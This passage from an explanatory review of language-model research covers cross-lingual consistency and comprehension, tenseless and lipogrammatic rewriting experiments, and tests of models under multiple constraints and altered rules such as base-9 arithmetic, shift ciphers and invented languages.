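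Even a weak model can often give the same answer in different languages, though. Lim and colleagues tested a model with 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages, and it averaged 47.8 per cent. If its answers in different languages were unrelated, a right answer in one language would be repeated in another about 48 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer about 17 per cent of the time. The actual figures were 66 and 44 per cent. Some of the excess must come from questions being easy or hard in every language, tempting wrong options and a bias towards one answer letter, but the gap for wrong answers is large.

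In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) point out a flaw in measuring transfer between languages by the share of right answers that carry over from one to another. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly in any language, half of its right English answers would be wrong in Swahili by chance. If the model then improved equally in both languages, the share would rise even though there was never a barrier between them.

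Their alternative is to ask each question ten times in each language and compare the success rates question by question. They fit a straight line through zero to these rates and use its slope as the score. A slope of 1 means that if a model gets a question right six times in ten in English, it also gets it right about six times in ten in other languages. On ECLeKTic, a test of facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages, OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters had an accuracy of 25.4 per cent in the other languages, against 18.0 per cent for its open model with 20 billion. More of the larger model's right answers also carried over. But both models had a slope of about 0.82, so the larger one had more knowledge but was no better at transferring it between languages.

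Across 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy in other languages rose almost linearly with accuracy in the source language. Bajpai and colleagues consider transfer between languages nearly solved for school mathematics and multiple-choice exams. We would expect this linear relationship if models used the same ability in every language. It could also arise because developers who improve a model's English data usually improve its data in other languages at the same time.

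### Comprehension in twelve languages

A model might do well on exams and still misread simple sentences. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, tested this with 40 short scenarios, each with a question. In one, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists adapted the English originals into eleven other languages, each into their own native language. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the test 40 times in each language, and 40 native speakers of each language took it once, all giving one-word answers. The table gives estimated accuracy, in per cent, for five of the twelve languages.

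| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

People did clearly better than the models in every comparison except GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian, where their lead was small enough to be due to chance. In Japanese, where people did best, the models got little more than half of these yes-or-no questions right.

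English was not the best language for any of the three models. It came sixth of twelve for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model translates everything into English and works there, because translating a Spanish question should add mistakes, not remove them. People found the Spanish questions about as easy as the English ones, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the result. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that the way tokenizers split words may suit some languages better than others.

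Each run included every question three times, and Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 answered more consistently in Japanese than people did. Given their low scores, they must have repeated many of their errors. The study doesn't compare the questions a model missed in Japanese with those it missed in English, so it doesn't show whether the same misreading caused errors in both languages. All three models are also old by now, and they had to answer in one word, so they couldn't reason in writing.

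### Current models

On some tasks, the newest models now do almost as well in other languages as in English. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 per cent in mathematics in English and 96.4 per cent in languages with little text online. In science, it scored 86.5 and 86.1 per cent. Open models' scores dropped much more in those languages.

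Scores this high barely help to compare the three hypotheses. A model that answers 99.2 per cent of the questions correctly in one language and 96.4 per cent in the other must answer at least 95.6 per cent correctly in both. It would also answer about 95.6 per cent correctly in both if its successes in the two languages were unrelated. Any evidence would have to come from the few questions it gets wrong.

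Longer tasks leave more room for failure. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14.0 points lower outside English when it had one attempt at each task. The gap shrank to 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, and grew to 17.5 when all three attempts had to succeed. So the model could often do the tasks in other languages, but less reliably than in English. Some of the gap may come from the test's translations, since agents did worse on the weaker of two sets.

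Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, think that unreliable answers explain most gaps in factual knowledge between languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash can correctly answer in Hindi that the organisation Kreeda Bharti dates from 1992, but it often gets the year wrong in Hebrew. Its Hebrew answers should be wild guesses if it can use the fact only in Hindi, but should scatter around 1992 if it is only less sure in Hebrew. In the second case, combining several Hebrew answers should give a result closer to the Hindi one.

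The researchers took ten answers per question in each language from five models, including GPT-5. Combining the answers brought agreement across languages to roughly 90 per cent on the ECLeKTic questions and about 95 per cent on exam questions that mixed languages between the question and its options. These percentages include questions that caused no trouble to begin with, so averaging can probably repair a smaller share of the real failures. A model could also get close to the right year with an informed guess. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a completely separate store of knowledge for each language.

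A more controlled experiment found less sharing, with most of the knowledge tested not crossing from English to Persian. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued a model's training in Persian after removing Persian text about the people and things in the test. The model then got 39.9 per cent right in Persian on facts it could have carried over from English, and 24.4 per cent, about the level of guessing, on the rest. A comparison model without this additional training showed no such gap, so the gap is unlikely to have arisen because the first group of facts was easier.

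Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, attribute such unevenness to what they call incidental multilingualism, in which developers train on whatever the web contains and skill in many languages emerges as a side effect. They asked five models, in 20 different English wordings, which languages they supported. Llama 4 Maverick listed between 1 and 183 languages, depending on the wording. They then had the model write a sentence in each language it had listed, and used a program to identify the language of each sentence. English was the only language the model both listed and produced every time. A model's list of supported languages is therefore poor evidence of what it can do.

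They also tested the models in 203 languages and allowed them to refuse. The models rarely refused, and mostly produced poor translations, text in the wrong language or faulty code. But one result suggests that models may read unfamiliar languages better than they write them. When given programming problems in all these languages, Claude Opus 4.6 only had to write Python, and its code passed the tests 85.5 per cent of the time. However, the problems derive from an English set that has been public since 2021, so the model may have recognised some of them.

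In a small demonstration, Mukherjee and colleagues had seven agents discuss exam questions, each playing a role such as doctor or lawyer. Accuracy was 75.0 per cent when all of them used English and 67.5 per cent when they used different languages. The agents may have understood the questions or each other less well, and the design can't separate these two explanations.

### When different answers are right

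Consistency between two languages is desirable only if the question has the same answer in both. In Swahili, people count the hours of the day from about six in the morning, so a shop that opens at eight opens at *saa mbili*, literally "hour two". A model that translated "eight" word for word would mislead its reader. Answers can also differ because laws do. Someone who asks in German at what age they can buy beer probably wants the German age, 16, while an American who asks in English needs to know that it is 21.

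Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) examine medical questions in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. Most multilingual medical tests translate questions and answers from one language and count any different answer as a mistake. But medical advice varies between countries even where the science is the same. American guidelines for deciding who needs osteoporosis treatment combine bone density with a tool that uses about ten variables, while guidelines in German-speaking countries use a tool with around fifty more variables. In a study they cite, a health chatbot for women in India lost marks for local dietary advice that didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

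Researchers asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it. Anthropologists favoured adapting it. Doctors and other medical professionals were divided, as were language technology researchers. Nobody had yet tested which policy serves patients better, and no medical benchmark separated questions that should have one answer everywhere, such as how a drug works, from those whose answers depend on local practice.

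Language is also a poor guide to what the person needs. A medical question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. A fair test of consistency would name the country in the question, so that "At what age can I buy beer in Germany?" has one right answer in any language. It would be a fault if the answer still changed with the language. If the question named no country, a model that always answered 21 would be consistent but often unhelpful. A model might answer this way if it treated every question as though an American had asked it in English.

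### Separate skills, a pivot or a shared representation

A model may answer a factual question the same way in two languages because it learned the fact separately in each. Questions with no right answer offer a way to avoid this problem. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested how models would vote on Swiss ballot proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with very few speakers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 per cent of the votes. It answered yes to slightly under half of them, so unrelated answers would have matched across all four languages only about 13 per cent of the time. Claude's answers matched on 93.8 per cent of the votes, Llama's on 58.3 per cent and Mistral's on 50.0 per cent. Mistral answered yes to 17 per cent of the proposals in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, though it refused many of the Romansh questions.

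This result is hard to explain if GPT-5.4 and Claude have wholly separate skills in each language. Romansh text is so scarce that they seem unlikely to have learned a government or party recommendation in that language for nearly every vote and repeated it. For facts, however, the Persian experiment and the remaining gaps on ECLeKTic are consistent with a model storing some knowledge in a form it can access more easily from one language than from another.

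The evidence also counts against the idea that models always work through English internally. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) instructed models to translate a question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. This raised accuracy on ECLeKTic by 9 points over a direct answer, while reasoning in the question's own language raised it by 6 points. If the models had already been doing all the work in English, the instruction should have made little difference. Having the model consider where the fact came from and then choose a language itself raised accuracy by 15 points, so English was not the best language for retrieving every fact.

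A model could also pivot through a language other than English. In a test across 43 languages, *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found that Claude's written reasoning sometimes switched to Russian when the question was in Kazakh. The switch might have gone unnoticed if one of the researchers hadn't happened to know both languages. A model's written reasoning may not match its internal processing, but the example suggests that English and no pivot at all aren't the only options. A model may convert a question into the closest language it knows well.

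Once the pivot hypothesis allows this, it is hard to tell a pivot from a shared task representation by a model's answers alone. Only mistakes caused by the conversion between languages would reveal a pivot, and a model that translates better makes fewer of them.

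## Prose without tense, without a letter or under other bans

A writing ban keeps the language the same but removes some of the ways of saying things in it. A model writing English without the letter "e" cannot use "the", "he", "before" or any regular past tense, since those end in "-ed". The model must both obey the ban (*compliance*) and keep the content correct and complete (*preservation*).

Compliance on its own shows nothing about understanding, because a program outside the model can enforce it. Roush, Basu and colleagues (2023), in *Most Language Models can be Poets too*, did this with GPT-2, a model from 2019. Before the model picked each token, their program removed every token that contained an "e". A word can contain an "e" only if one of its tokens does, so this filter blocks every such word. The researchers used books whose authors had avoided the letter, including Ernest Vincent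 Wright's novel *Gadsby*. Without the filter, GPT-2 broke the ban 28.2 per cent of the time, and further training on such books reduced this to 0.3 per cent. With the filter, it never broke the ban.

The filter also lowered GPT-2's *perplexity* on the books from 237 to 212. Perplexity is lower when a model gives a text higher probability. The books contain no "e", so blocking tokens with that letter left more probability for the words that actually come next. Perplexity therefore had to fall, even though GPT-2 understood the books no better than before. Roush and colleagues saw filtered models produce gibberish, repetitive text and computer code.

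### Tense, aspect and time reference

A ban on tense suits the puzzle about Ann, Ben and Carla better than a ban on a letter, because the puzzle is about the order of events, which English verbs partly express.

*Tense* is a grammatical marking, usually on the verb, that places an event in time relative to the moment of speaking or another moment. "Ann left" is in the past tense and "Ann leaves" is in the present. *Aspect* is the marking that presents an event as complete or still under way. "Ann left" and "Ann was leaving" are both past, but only "left" implies that she went. *Time reference* is whatever a sentence conveys about when things happen, by any means, including words such as "yesterday" and "before".

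Mandarin verbs have no tense endings. *Zuótiān wǒ qù Běijīng* means "Yesterday I went to Beijing" and *Míngtiān wǒ qù Běijīng* means "Tomorrow I'm going to Beijing", with the same verb, *qù*, in both. Speakers show when events happen through time words such as *zuótiān* ("yesterday"), words for "before" and "after", context, and aspect particles such as *le*, which marks an event as complete. *Le* also appears in sentences about the future, such as *Míngtiān wǒ chī le fàn jiù zǒu*, "Tomorrow I'll leave once I've eaten", so it isn't a past tense marker. The start of the puzzle becomes *Ān zài Běn dào zhīqián líkāi le*, word for word "Ann at Ben arrive before leave *le*". This still gives the order of events, so the task doesn't depend on tense.

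"Write this without tense" could mean two things in English. It could mean using the *timeless present* of plot summaries, as in "Ann leaves before Ben arrives", which refers to no particular date but is still in the present tense, as the "-s" on each verb shows. It could also mean using no tensed verbs, which leaves the writer to rely on nouns, adjectives, participles and infinitives, as in "Ann's departure before Ben's arrival". A model that replies in the timeless present may simply have understood the request in the first sense, so a fair test has to specify which sense is meant.

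### Ann, Ben and Carla without tense

Both of these versions of the puzzle avoid tensed verbs:

- **Order kept:** Ann's departure before Ben's arrival, and Ben's arrival before Carla's call. Ann already gone by the time of the call?
- **Order lost:** Ann's departure, Ben's arrival and Carla's call, all on the same day. Ann already gone by the time of the call?

Someone who read only the version that lost the order would probably still guess yes, because people tend to list events in the order they happened. But that version doesn't rule out that Carla called first. A tester could make the guess fail by starting from "Carla called after Ben arrived, and Ben arrived after Ann left". The task is the same, but this sentence mentions the events in reverse, so a bare list of them suggests the wrong order.

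Even the version that keeps the order is less impressive than it looks. English uses "before" with nouns as well as with clauses, so a model could turn each clause into a noun phrase and leave "before" where it was. Headlines, diaries and stage directions offer plenty of examples of this style. It is harder when the verb form alone carries the order:

- When Carla called, Ann had left.
- When Carla called, Ann left.

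"Had left" means Ann was gone before Carla called, while "left" means she went when Carla called, perhaps because of the call. Replacing the verbs with nouns gives "At Carla's call, Ann's departure" in both cases, which obeys the ban but loses the difference. To keep it, a writer needs something like "Ann already gone at the time of Carla's call" for the first and "Carla's call, then Ann's departure" for the second.

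A model that did this reliably for many such pairs would be using the verb forms to work out which event came first, then expressing the order by other means. Reuse of surface patterns would not easily explain this, because the originals differ by a single word. A pivot could explain it, though, if the model first turned the sentence into ordinary English such as "Ann left before Carla called" and then edited out the tense.

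To score whether the rewritten sentences preserve the order of events, a tester could give them to people who hadn't seen the originals and ask which event came first. If the order got lost, the tester could ask the model the same question about the original. A right answer would mean that the model had read the order correctly and lost it in the writing, while a wrong answer would point to a misreading.

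### The nearest tests

No published study seems to have asked models for tenseless prose and then checked whether the order of events survived. The closest tests ask for one tense rather than another. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) includes a pair of conflicting instructions, one to write in the past tense and one in the present. A program labels the verbs and calculates the share in the past tense. This measures only compliance, so "When Carla called, Ann left" would get full marks as a past-tense version of "When Carla calls, Ann has left", although Ann no longer leaves before the call.

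*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) examines how two small models represent tense and aspect internally. It prompts the models for sentences in a named tense with one verb each, so a sentence need not describe one event as happening before another. Zimmerman and colleagues instead used made-up tense endings in invented languages.

A study of aspect comes closer to testing what tenseless prose has to preserve. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on 16 short stories adapted from linguistic research on human readers. In one story, Lena either "ran" or "was running" down the stairs, depending on the version. The models then had to judge phrases such as "Lena downstairs". The table gives the percentage of expected answers.

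| Verb in the story | Phrase to judge | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ran | Lena downstairs | true | 88 | 88 |
| ran | Lena not downstairs | false | 89 | 93 |
| was running | Lena downstairs | false | 35 | 61 |
| was running | Lena not downstairs | true | 18 | 71 |

A model that ignored the verb form and treated every event as finished would score 100 in the two "ran" rows and 0 in the others. The models' scores are close to that. Negation can't be the main problem, because the models handled "not downstairs" well when the verb was "ran".

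The phrases have no verb, so the models were in effect judging tenseless renderings of the story. If they applied the same interpretation in their own writing, they would turn "Lena was running down the stairs" into "Lena downstairs", which obeys the ban but gets the story wrong.

The expected answers are open to some dispute. Someone running down the stairs early in a story may well be at the bottom by the end, and many of the human readers seem to have thought so. The models could also answer "both" or "can't decide", but did so in only 9 per cent of responses. Removing the rest of the story did not solve the problem either.

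In another experiment, verb form did influence the models. Rob either "washed" or "was washing" the dishes, Alisha started arranging flowers in a vase, and several sentences later there was a loud noise. Like people, models named the dishes as the cause more often after "was washing" than after "washed", though most named them less often than people did. Larger models came closer to the human results here, but not in the judgements about Lena. de Langis and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on the typical case, in which a past event in a story is finished. Their misreadings are more striking because the models could explain what aspect is when asked. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

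### *The Great Gatsby* without "e"

Researchers studying letter bans have measured whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning as well as whether it obeys the ban. In *Gatsby without the 'E'*, Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had three small models rewrite F. Scott Fitzgerald's novel one paragraph at a time. Their first prompt was "Rewrite the text without using the letter e", which the models often obeyed literally by deleting the letter from words. The researchers then asked for no words containing the letter, fine-tuned the models on paraphrase pairs, and blocked every token with an "e". They also replaced names with fixed substitutes, because Miss Baker might otherwise become Miss Bakar on one page and Miss Baking on another. For each paragraph, they kept the candidate closest in meaning to the original.

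The researchers measured closeness with a separate model that turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings should get similar lists, and the *cosine similarity* between two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction. The best of the three models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.71. Deleting every "e" from Fitzgerald's text scored 0.61, with perfect compliance. That gap looks small, given that deletion produces "In my youngr and mor vulnrabl yars" rather than a real rewrite, so the scale is hard to interpret. Without the training on paraphrases, similarity over the first 200 paragraphs fell from 0.69 to 0.30, and compliance was still perfect.

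The samples are more revealing than the averages. Early in the novel, the narrator's father tells him to remember that other people haven't had his advantages. In the version without "e", the narrator gives the advice to his father, and it includes the self-contradictory words "you had not had as much luck as you had".

The researchers also banned each of the other letters in turn. In the version without "n", the father asks his son to remember "all those people who have the same privileges as you", the opposite of the original. The ban rules out "no", "not", "never" and "n't", but "Few people had the privileges you had" contains no "n" and keeps the point. The ban on "d" affects tense because it rules out "told", "said" and "-ed". In that version, "he told me" becomes "he tells me", which turns a remembered piece of advice into a habit. The sample for the ban on "u" is Fitzgerald's sentence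 unchanged, including its many u's, so the perfect compliance reported for "e" can't have held for every letter.

The paper's main finding about decay is that banning any one of the 16 rarest letters, up to and including "u", gave about the same similarity. The abstract's wording is easy to misread, as it mentions "excluding up to 3.6% of the most common letters" with minimal impact on meaning. The 3.6 per cent is the frequency of "u" alone, and the finding concerns the rarest letters, not the most common. It doesn't mean that a writer can drop all 16 at once.

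Similarity fell roughly in a straight line as the banned letters' share of ordinary English text rose, reaching the level of noise at about 40 per cent. Banning all the vowels left little except brackets. The paper's introduction calls the fall in similarity exponential, but its later analysis and its plot on a linear scale show a straight line.

Some of this decay comes from English rather than the models, because anyone would find it harder to retell *Gatsby* with half the alphabet. The study has no human rewrites for comparison. Wright wrote a novel of over 50,000 words without "e", but he could choose a plot to suit his vocabulary. The models' task is closer to Gilbert Adair's, who had to preserve a story he hadn't chosen when he translated Georges Perec's e-less French novel *La Disparition* into e-less English.

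### Spelling and tokens

A model may interpret a sentence correctly and still miss that one of its words breaks a ban. Because the model takes in tokens, not letters, it has to learn spelling indirectly, for example from texts that spell words out.

Tokens also complicate filters. Roush and colleagues point out that most of their filters are designed for models that write each word as a single token. A filter that allowed only words of more than three letters would wrongly block "un" as the start of "unhappy". The output doesn't show whether a token is a whole word or a piece of one, and a model sometimes builds a word from pieces even when the whole word is in its vocabulary. Roush and colleagues would prefer models whose tokens are whole words. One such model has a vocabulary of 267,735 tokens, over five times as many as GPT-3, so it needs more memory and computing power.

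If tokens were the main obstacle, models should do well on bans involving grammar and badly on those involving letters. Calderaro, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta (2025) tested both kinds of constraint in Italian in *The OuLiBench Benchmark*, taking the idea from Oulipo, a French group of writers who set themselves artificial rules. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates, in per cent, for four commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini) and four smaller Italian ones, all tested without worked examples in the prompt.

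| Constraint | Commercial models | Italian models |
|---|---|---|
| Active, passive or reflexive verb | 89–100 | 59–99 |
| Given order of subject, verb and object | 86–100 | 8–16 |
| Same first letter in every word | 91–99 | 1–73 |
| No use of a given letter | 73–89 | 28–59 |
| Exact number of words | 9–34 | 3–27 |
| Exact number of letters | 0–14 | 0–15 |

The commercial models' results partly fit the prediction. The models were good at grammar and very bad at counting letters, but they nearly always managed to start every word with the same letter, so they do have some information about spelling. They were also bad at counting words, even though their sentences got longer when the prompt asked for more words. Part of the difficulty must therefore be keeping count.

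The benchmark provides little evidence of whether models can preserve content under a constraint, because they could choose any sentence they liked. The researchers also checked by hand only the sentences that had already passed. Some of those passes were shallow. Asked to rearrange the letters of a sentence into a new one, two of the Italian models merely reordered the words, turning *Il sole splende* ("The sun shines") into *Splende il sole*. This complies because the letters are the same, and these two models scored 88 and 90 per cent.

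Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 more recent models in English. They avoided a forbidden word 90 per cent of the time but a forbidden letter only 51 per cent of the time. A letter ban is harder to keep, because a letter turns up in many places where a single word would not. Texts that broke the letter ban only narrowly missed, since the average mark with partial credit was close to 100 per cent. Most breaches came in the first fifth of the text. Vasileva takes this to mean that models use the letter at once or not at all. A simpler explanation may be that an essay usually names its subject in its first sentence, and that name may contain the letter.

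A filter can help to separate spelling failures from failures of meaning. In the *Gatsby* experiment, the filter blocked words containing an "n", so the models didn't need to know which words those were, and the lost "not" wasn't a spelling mistake. It may not have been a misunderstanding either. A model that writes from left to right can write "all those people who" before it reaches the point where it needs "haven't", which is blocked. A tester could check by letting the model draft and revise freely while a program flags banned letters. If the negation still disappeared, or if the model judged a sentence with the opposite meaning to be a faithful rewrite, misunderstanding would be the better explanation.

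### Several bans at once

Vasileva mainly studies how models perform as instructions accumulate. Her prompts combined between one and twelve instructions from 36 types that a program can check, such as avoiding a letter, writing a set number of paragraphs or using no digits. With eight instructions, the models obeyed each one about 41 per cent of the time but obeyed all eight in only 5.7 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 did best, but even it failed more than half of the prompts with seven instructions. Twelve of the 15 models were already failing more than half with three or fewer.

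Much of this follows from multiplying probabilities. A model that obeys each instruction 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated failures, will obey eight together only 43 per cent of the time (0.9^8). Vasileva found that failures were nearly unrelated, except when instructions depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. But the averages combine models that performed very differently. If every model had a 41 per cent chance with each instruction, fewer than one response in a thousand would satisfy all eight, so the 5.7 per cent must come largely from the stronger models.

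Multiplying the success rates for individual instructions explains only part of the drop, because each instruction also became harder to follow as others were added. The average success rate per instruction started at about 72 per cent and shrank by roughly a twelfth with each addition. Asking for a plan first didn't help. Giving three of the models five attempts did, but only about two fifths as much as it would have if the attempts were independent, because a model tended to repeat the same failure.

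Some failures had causes other than an inability to comply. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the prompts that they failed but that were possible to satisfy. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva quadrupled its output limit. The successes also need caution, because the programs checked only compliance. When an instruction called for code blocks, 82.4 per cent of the passing responses contained empty ones.

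This is a reason to impose only one ban at a time on the puzzle about Ann. A model that had to solve it without tense, without the letter "e" and in exactly twenty words might fail even if it had the order of events right.

### A ban that needs history

Following a ban can require knowledge beyond spelling and grammar. *LLM Challenge*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, tries writing a sentence with only words that appear in no translation of the Bible. Nobody can check every translation, but no translator would need a word for something invented or discovered long after the Bible was written. "Koalas metabolize eucalyptus" passes for that reason, as does "Microchips reprogrammed cybernetic firmware Bluetooth", though it hardly makes sense. To choose words this way, a model has to know roughly when things were invented or discovered, which it can't work out from the letters of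 a word.

Several models from 2024 failed at first, and later ones mostly succeeded. GPT-4.5, which doesn't reason at length before answering, did the task much more easily than o3, which is built to do so. The essay concludes that the task depends more on recalling the right words than on reasoning. Most models kept returning to computing jargon, but when the user asked o3-pro for something different in kind, it moved on to animals unknown to the biblical writers, then to abstract mathematics, linguistics and chemistry. A single learned association between "modern" and "technology" could explain the jargon, but not that range. However, these were informal sessions, and the essayist sorted the results into good and bad himself.

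The models also complied with some bans by writing nonsense. o3-pro wrote "Zarphic glyptoflux quizzles numbatrons", whose words appear in no Bible because the model made them up. GPT-5 Pro built nonsense words around letter pairs such as "qj", and GPT-5.2 Pro once produced long strings of random letters. In other answers, models used banned words and made excuses, for example that "mining" was allowed because it referred to cryptocurrency, although the ban covers a word in every sense.

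A ban on words that appear in the Bible also restricts tense. Most Bibles contain "will" and "should", so the valid sentences stay in the present or the past. "The" and "because" are also banned, and many attempts became strings of nouns. The essay doubts that anyone could write a meaningful story with the remaining words, so the ban tests what a model knows but is a poor test of preservation.

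## Invented languages and altered rules

A correct answer to a familiar puzzle doesn't show whether the model followed the instructions or habit. Researchers can test which it followed by changing a rule so that the habitual answer is wrong.

Arithmetic in base 9 is a simple case. Base 9 has no digit 9, so counting goes 7, 8, 10, 11, and "10" stands for nine. To add 45 and 38, a solver starts on the right, where 5 plus 8 makes thirteen, or one nine and four left over. The solver writes 4 and carries 1. On the left, 4 plus 3 plus 1 makes 8, so the answer is 84. A solver who adds in base 10 out of habit gets 83.

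The tester has to choose the sums carefully, because 12 plus 34 is 46 in both systems and a right answer there doesn't show which one the model used. Wrong answers are informative too. A model that writes 83 has probably gone back to base 10, while one that writes 85 seems to have used the new rule and miscalculated.

### Familiar tasks with one convention changed

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied this idea to arithmetic, programming and other tasks. In one task, the model had to use a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, so position 1 in the list a, b, c holds a rather than b. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), there were 11 such tasks, and the models included GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM-2. The survey describes each task as a function that turns a question into an answer, given some assumptions about the world. The altered version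 keeps the question but changes an assumption.

A model might fail because it missed the rule change, so the researchers added a comprehension check, an easier question about the new rule. For base 9, a suitable question would be what number comes after 8.

The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, with or without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 did worse even though it usually passed the comprehension check. In most cases, the models still scored above chance under the altered rule. The researchers take this to mean that the models have the targeted ability to some degree, but that there are limits to how abstract it is.

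That seems a fair reading. A model that could only recite would not be expected to beat chance in base 9, and a model with one fully general method should not lose so much accuracy when the base changes. But a large drop could also occur if a general method competed with memorised sums, as happens in small networks partway through learning clock arithmetic. People who have used base 10 all their lives would also make mistakes in base 9.

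### Ciphers that differ only in familiarity

Ciphers let researchers vary familiarity while keeping the procedure the same. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives an example in which a shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?" People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. A model has therefore probably seen far more text with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, although the same method undoes both.

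A follow-up gave models single encoded words, such as "FDW", which is "CAT" with a shift of 3. Its full title, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024): *Probability, Memorization, and Noisy Reasoning*, names three influences on how well step-by-step reasoning works. Each of them should leave a different trace in a cipher test:

- **Memorization** should produce unusually good results at a shift of 13, compared with 12 or 14.
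- **Noisy reasoning** should make results worse as the shift grows. Suppose a model moves back one letter at a time and gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. A five-letter word takes 15 steps at a shift of 3, and the model decodes it correctly 86 per cent of the time. At a shift of 12, the word takes 60 steps and the success rate falls to 55 per cent.
- **Probability** should pull the answers towards common words. The code "FDZ" stands for "CAW", but a model might well write "CAT" or "CAR".

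All three influences could affect the same answer, so a test like this can estimate how much each contributes instead of just classifying models as reasoning or reciting.

These experiments began before developers commonly trained models to reason at length before answering, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do. One comparison below, of the same model with and without such reasoning, suggests that reasoning can make a very large difference.

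### Languages that nobody has written in

Altered-rule tasks change one convention in something the model knows well. Zimmerman and colleagues went further by describing whole fictional languages to models without showing them any finished answers. They wanted rules that a language learner could plausibly follow but that ordinary text gives no reason to follow, so they avoided tasks that depend on counting or mathematics, which would test something other than language.

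The researchers tested four models in five settings: OpenAI's GPT-4o; OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, which has public training data; Llama 3, trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions; and Alibaba's Qwen3, with its "thinking" mode on and off. In thinking mode, Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers collected 50 separate outputs for each rule in each setting. They wrote three versions of each prompt so that the results wouldn't depend on one wording, although a copying error left one prompt with only two.

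The paper is inconsistent about which OpenAI model was used. The text and results refer to GPT-4o, but the list of model details gives the identifier "gpt-4", which belongs to an older model.

The researchers checked in several ways whether the models could have seen the test material. Their search of training collections found only one string from it, in an embroidery software manual and a programmer's question about email links. They also used a program that comes close to a literal stochastic parrot. It finds the longest ending of a given text that occurs in a training collection, then looks up which token most often came next. They tried this from 12 starting points in two translation tasks. A collection's most common next token was part of the right answer in only one case, and that token didn't match the answer's first three characters.

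A system that only continued text in the usual way would therefore fail these tasks. The checks can't exclude every leak into the training data, which OpenAI doesn't publish. During early trials, ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of a rule weeks after the researchers typed it in. They think it very unlikely that such material reached the tested models, but can't rule it out.

### Seeing odd letter pairs and being told to use them

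The story experiment with rare letter pairs, such as "VF", "PX" and "ZD", controlled for the tendency to repeat what a prompt contains. The researchers used two prompts that contained the list of pairs and a third that contained only a request for a short story. The table gives the median percentage of letter pairs that were rare, after the researchers removed repeated prompts and written reasoning from the outputs.

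| Setting | English story, no list in the prompt | English story, list in the prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 57 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0.6 | 71 |
| Qwen with thinking | 0 | 2.1 | 63 |

When the prompt included the list, every one of GPT-4o's 50 stories in the new language had a larger share of rare pairs than any of its 50 English stories.

Zimmerman and colleagues compare this to the distinction between use and mention. "Cats are asleep" uses the word "cats", while "'cats' has four letters" only mentions it. The English-story prompt mentions the pairs, and the other prompt requires the model to use them.

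The small rise in the middle column could reflect a storytelling choice rather than mechanical echoing. The researchers noticed that Qwen sometimes worked rare pairs into a proper English story, and many of the heroes were historical linguists, often named Dr. Elara Voss. A writer given an odd list of letters and asked for a story might reasonably invent a linguist who studies them.

The high figures in the last column are weaker evidence of understanding. One sample answer begins "XJ QV ZJ QP ZD FV QE", and nobody can say whether it tells a story. A model that picked pairs from the list at random would score extremely well. The experiment shows that the instruction determined how the model used the list, but it measures compliance in a task where the model had no content to preserve. The two prompts also differ in more than the role of the list, since only one explicitly asks for English.

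### A verb that doesn't belong

Another invented language is ordinary English, except that the speaker puts a second verb next to every verb. This extra verb is irrelevant to the sentence and ends in "-qw". In one version of the prompt, the model is told only that the extra verb is irrelevant. A stricter version adds that the verb should feel random and that the two verbs should not be "closely related, synonymous, or antonymous".

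Verbs that occur near each other in English are usually related in meaning, so habits from ordinary English make the stricter rule harder to follow. The researchers used cosine similarity to measure how close the paired verbs were in meaning, as in the *Gatsby* experiment.

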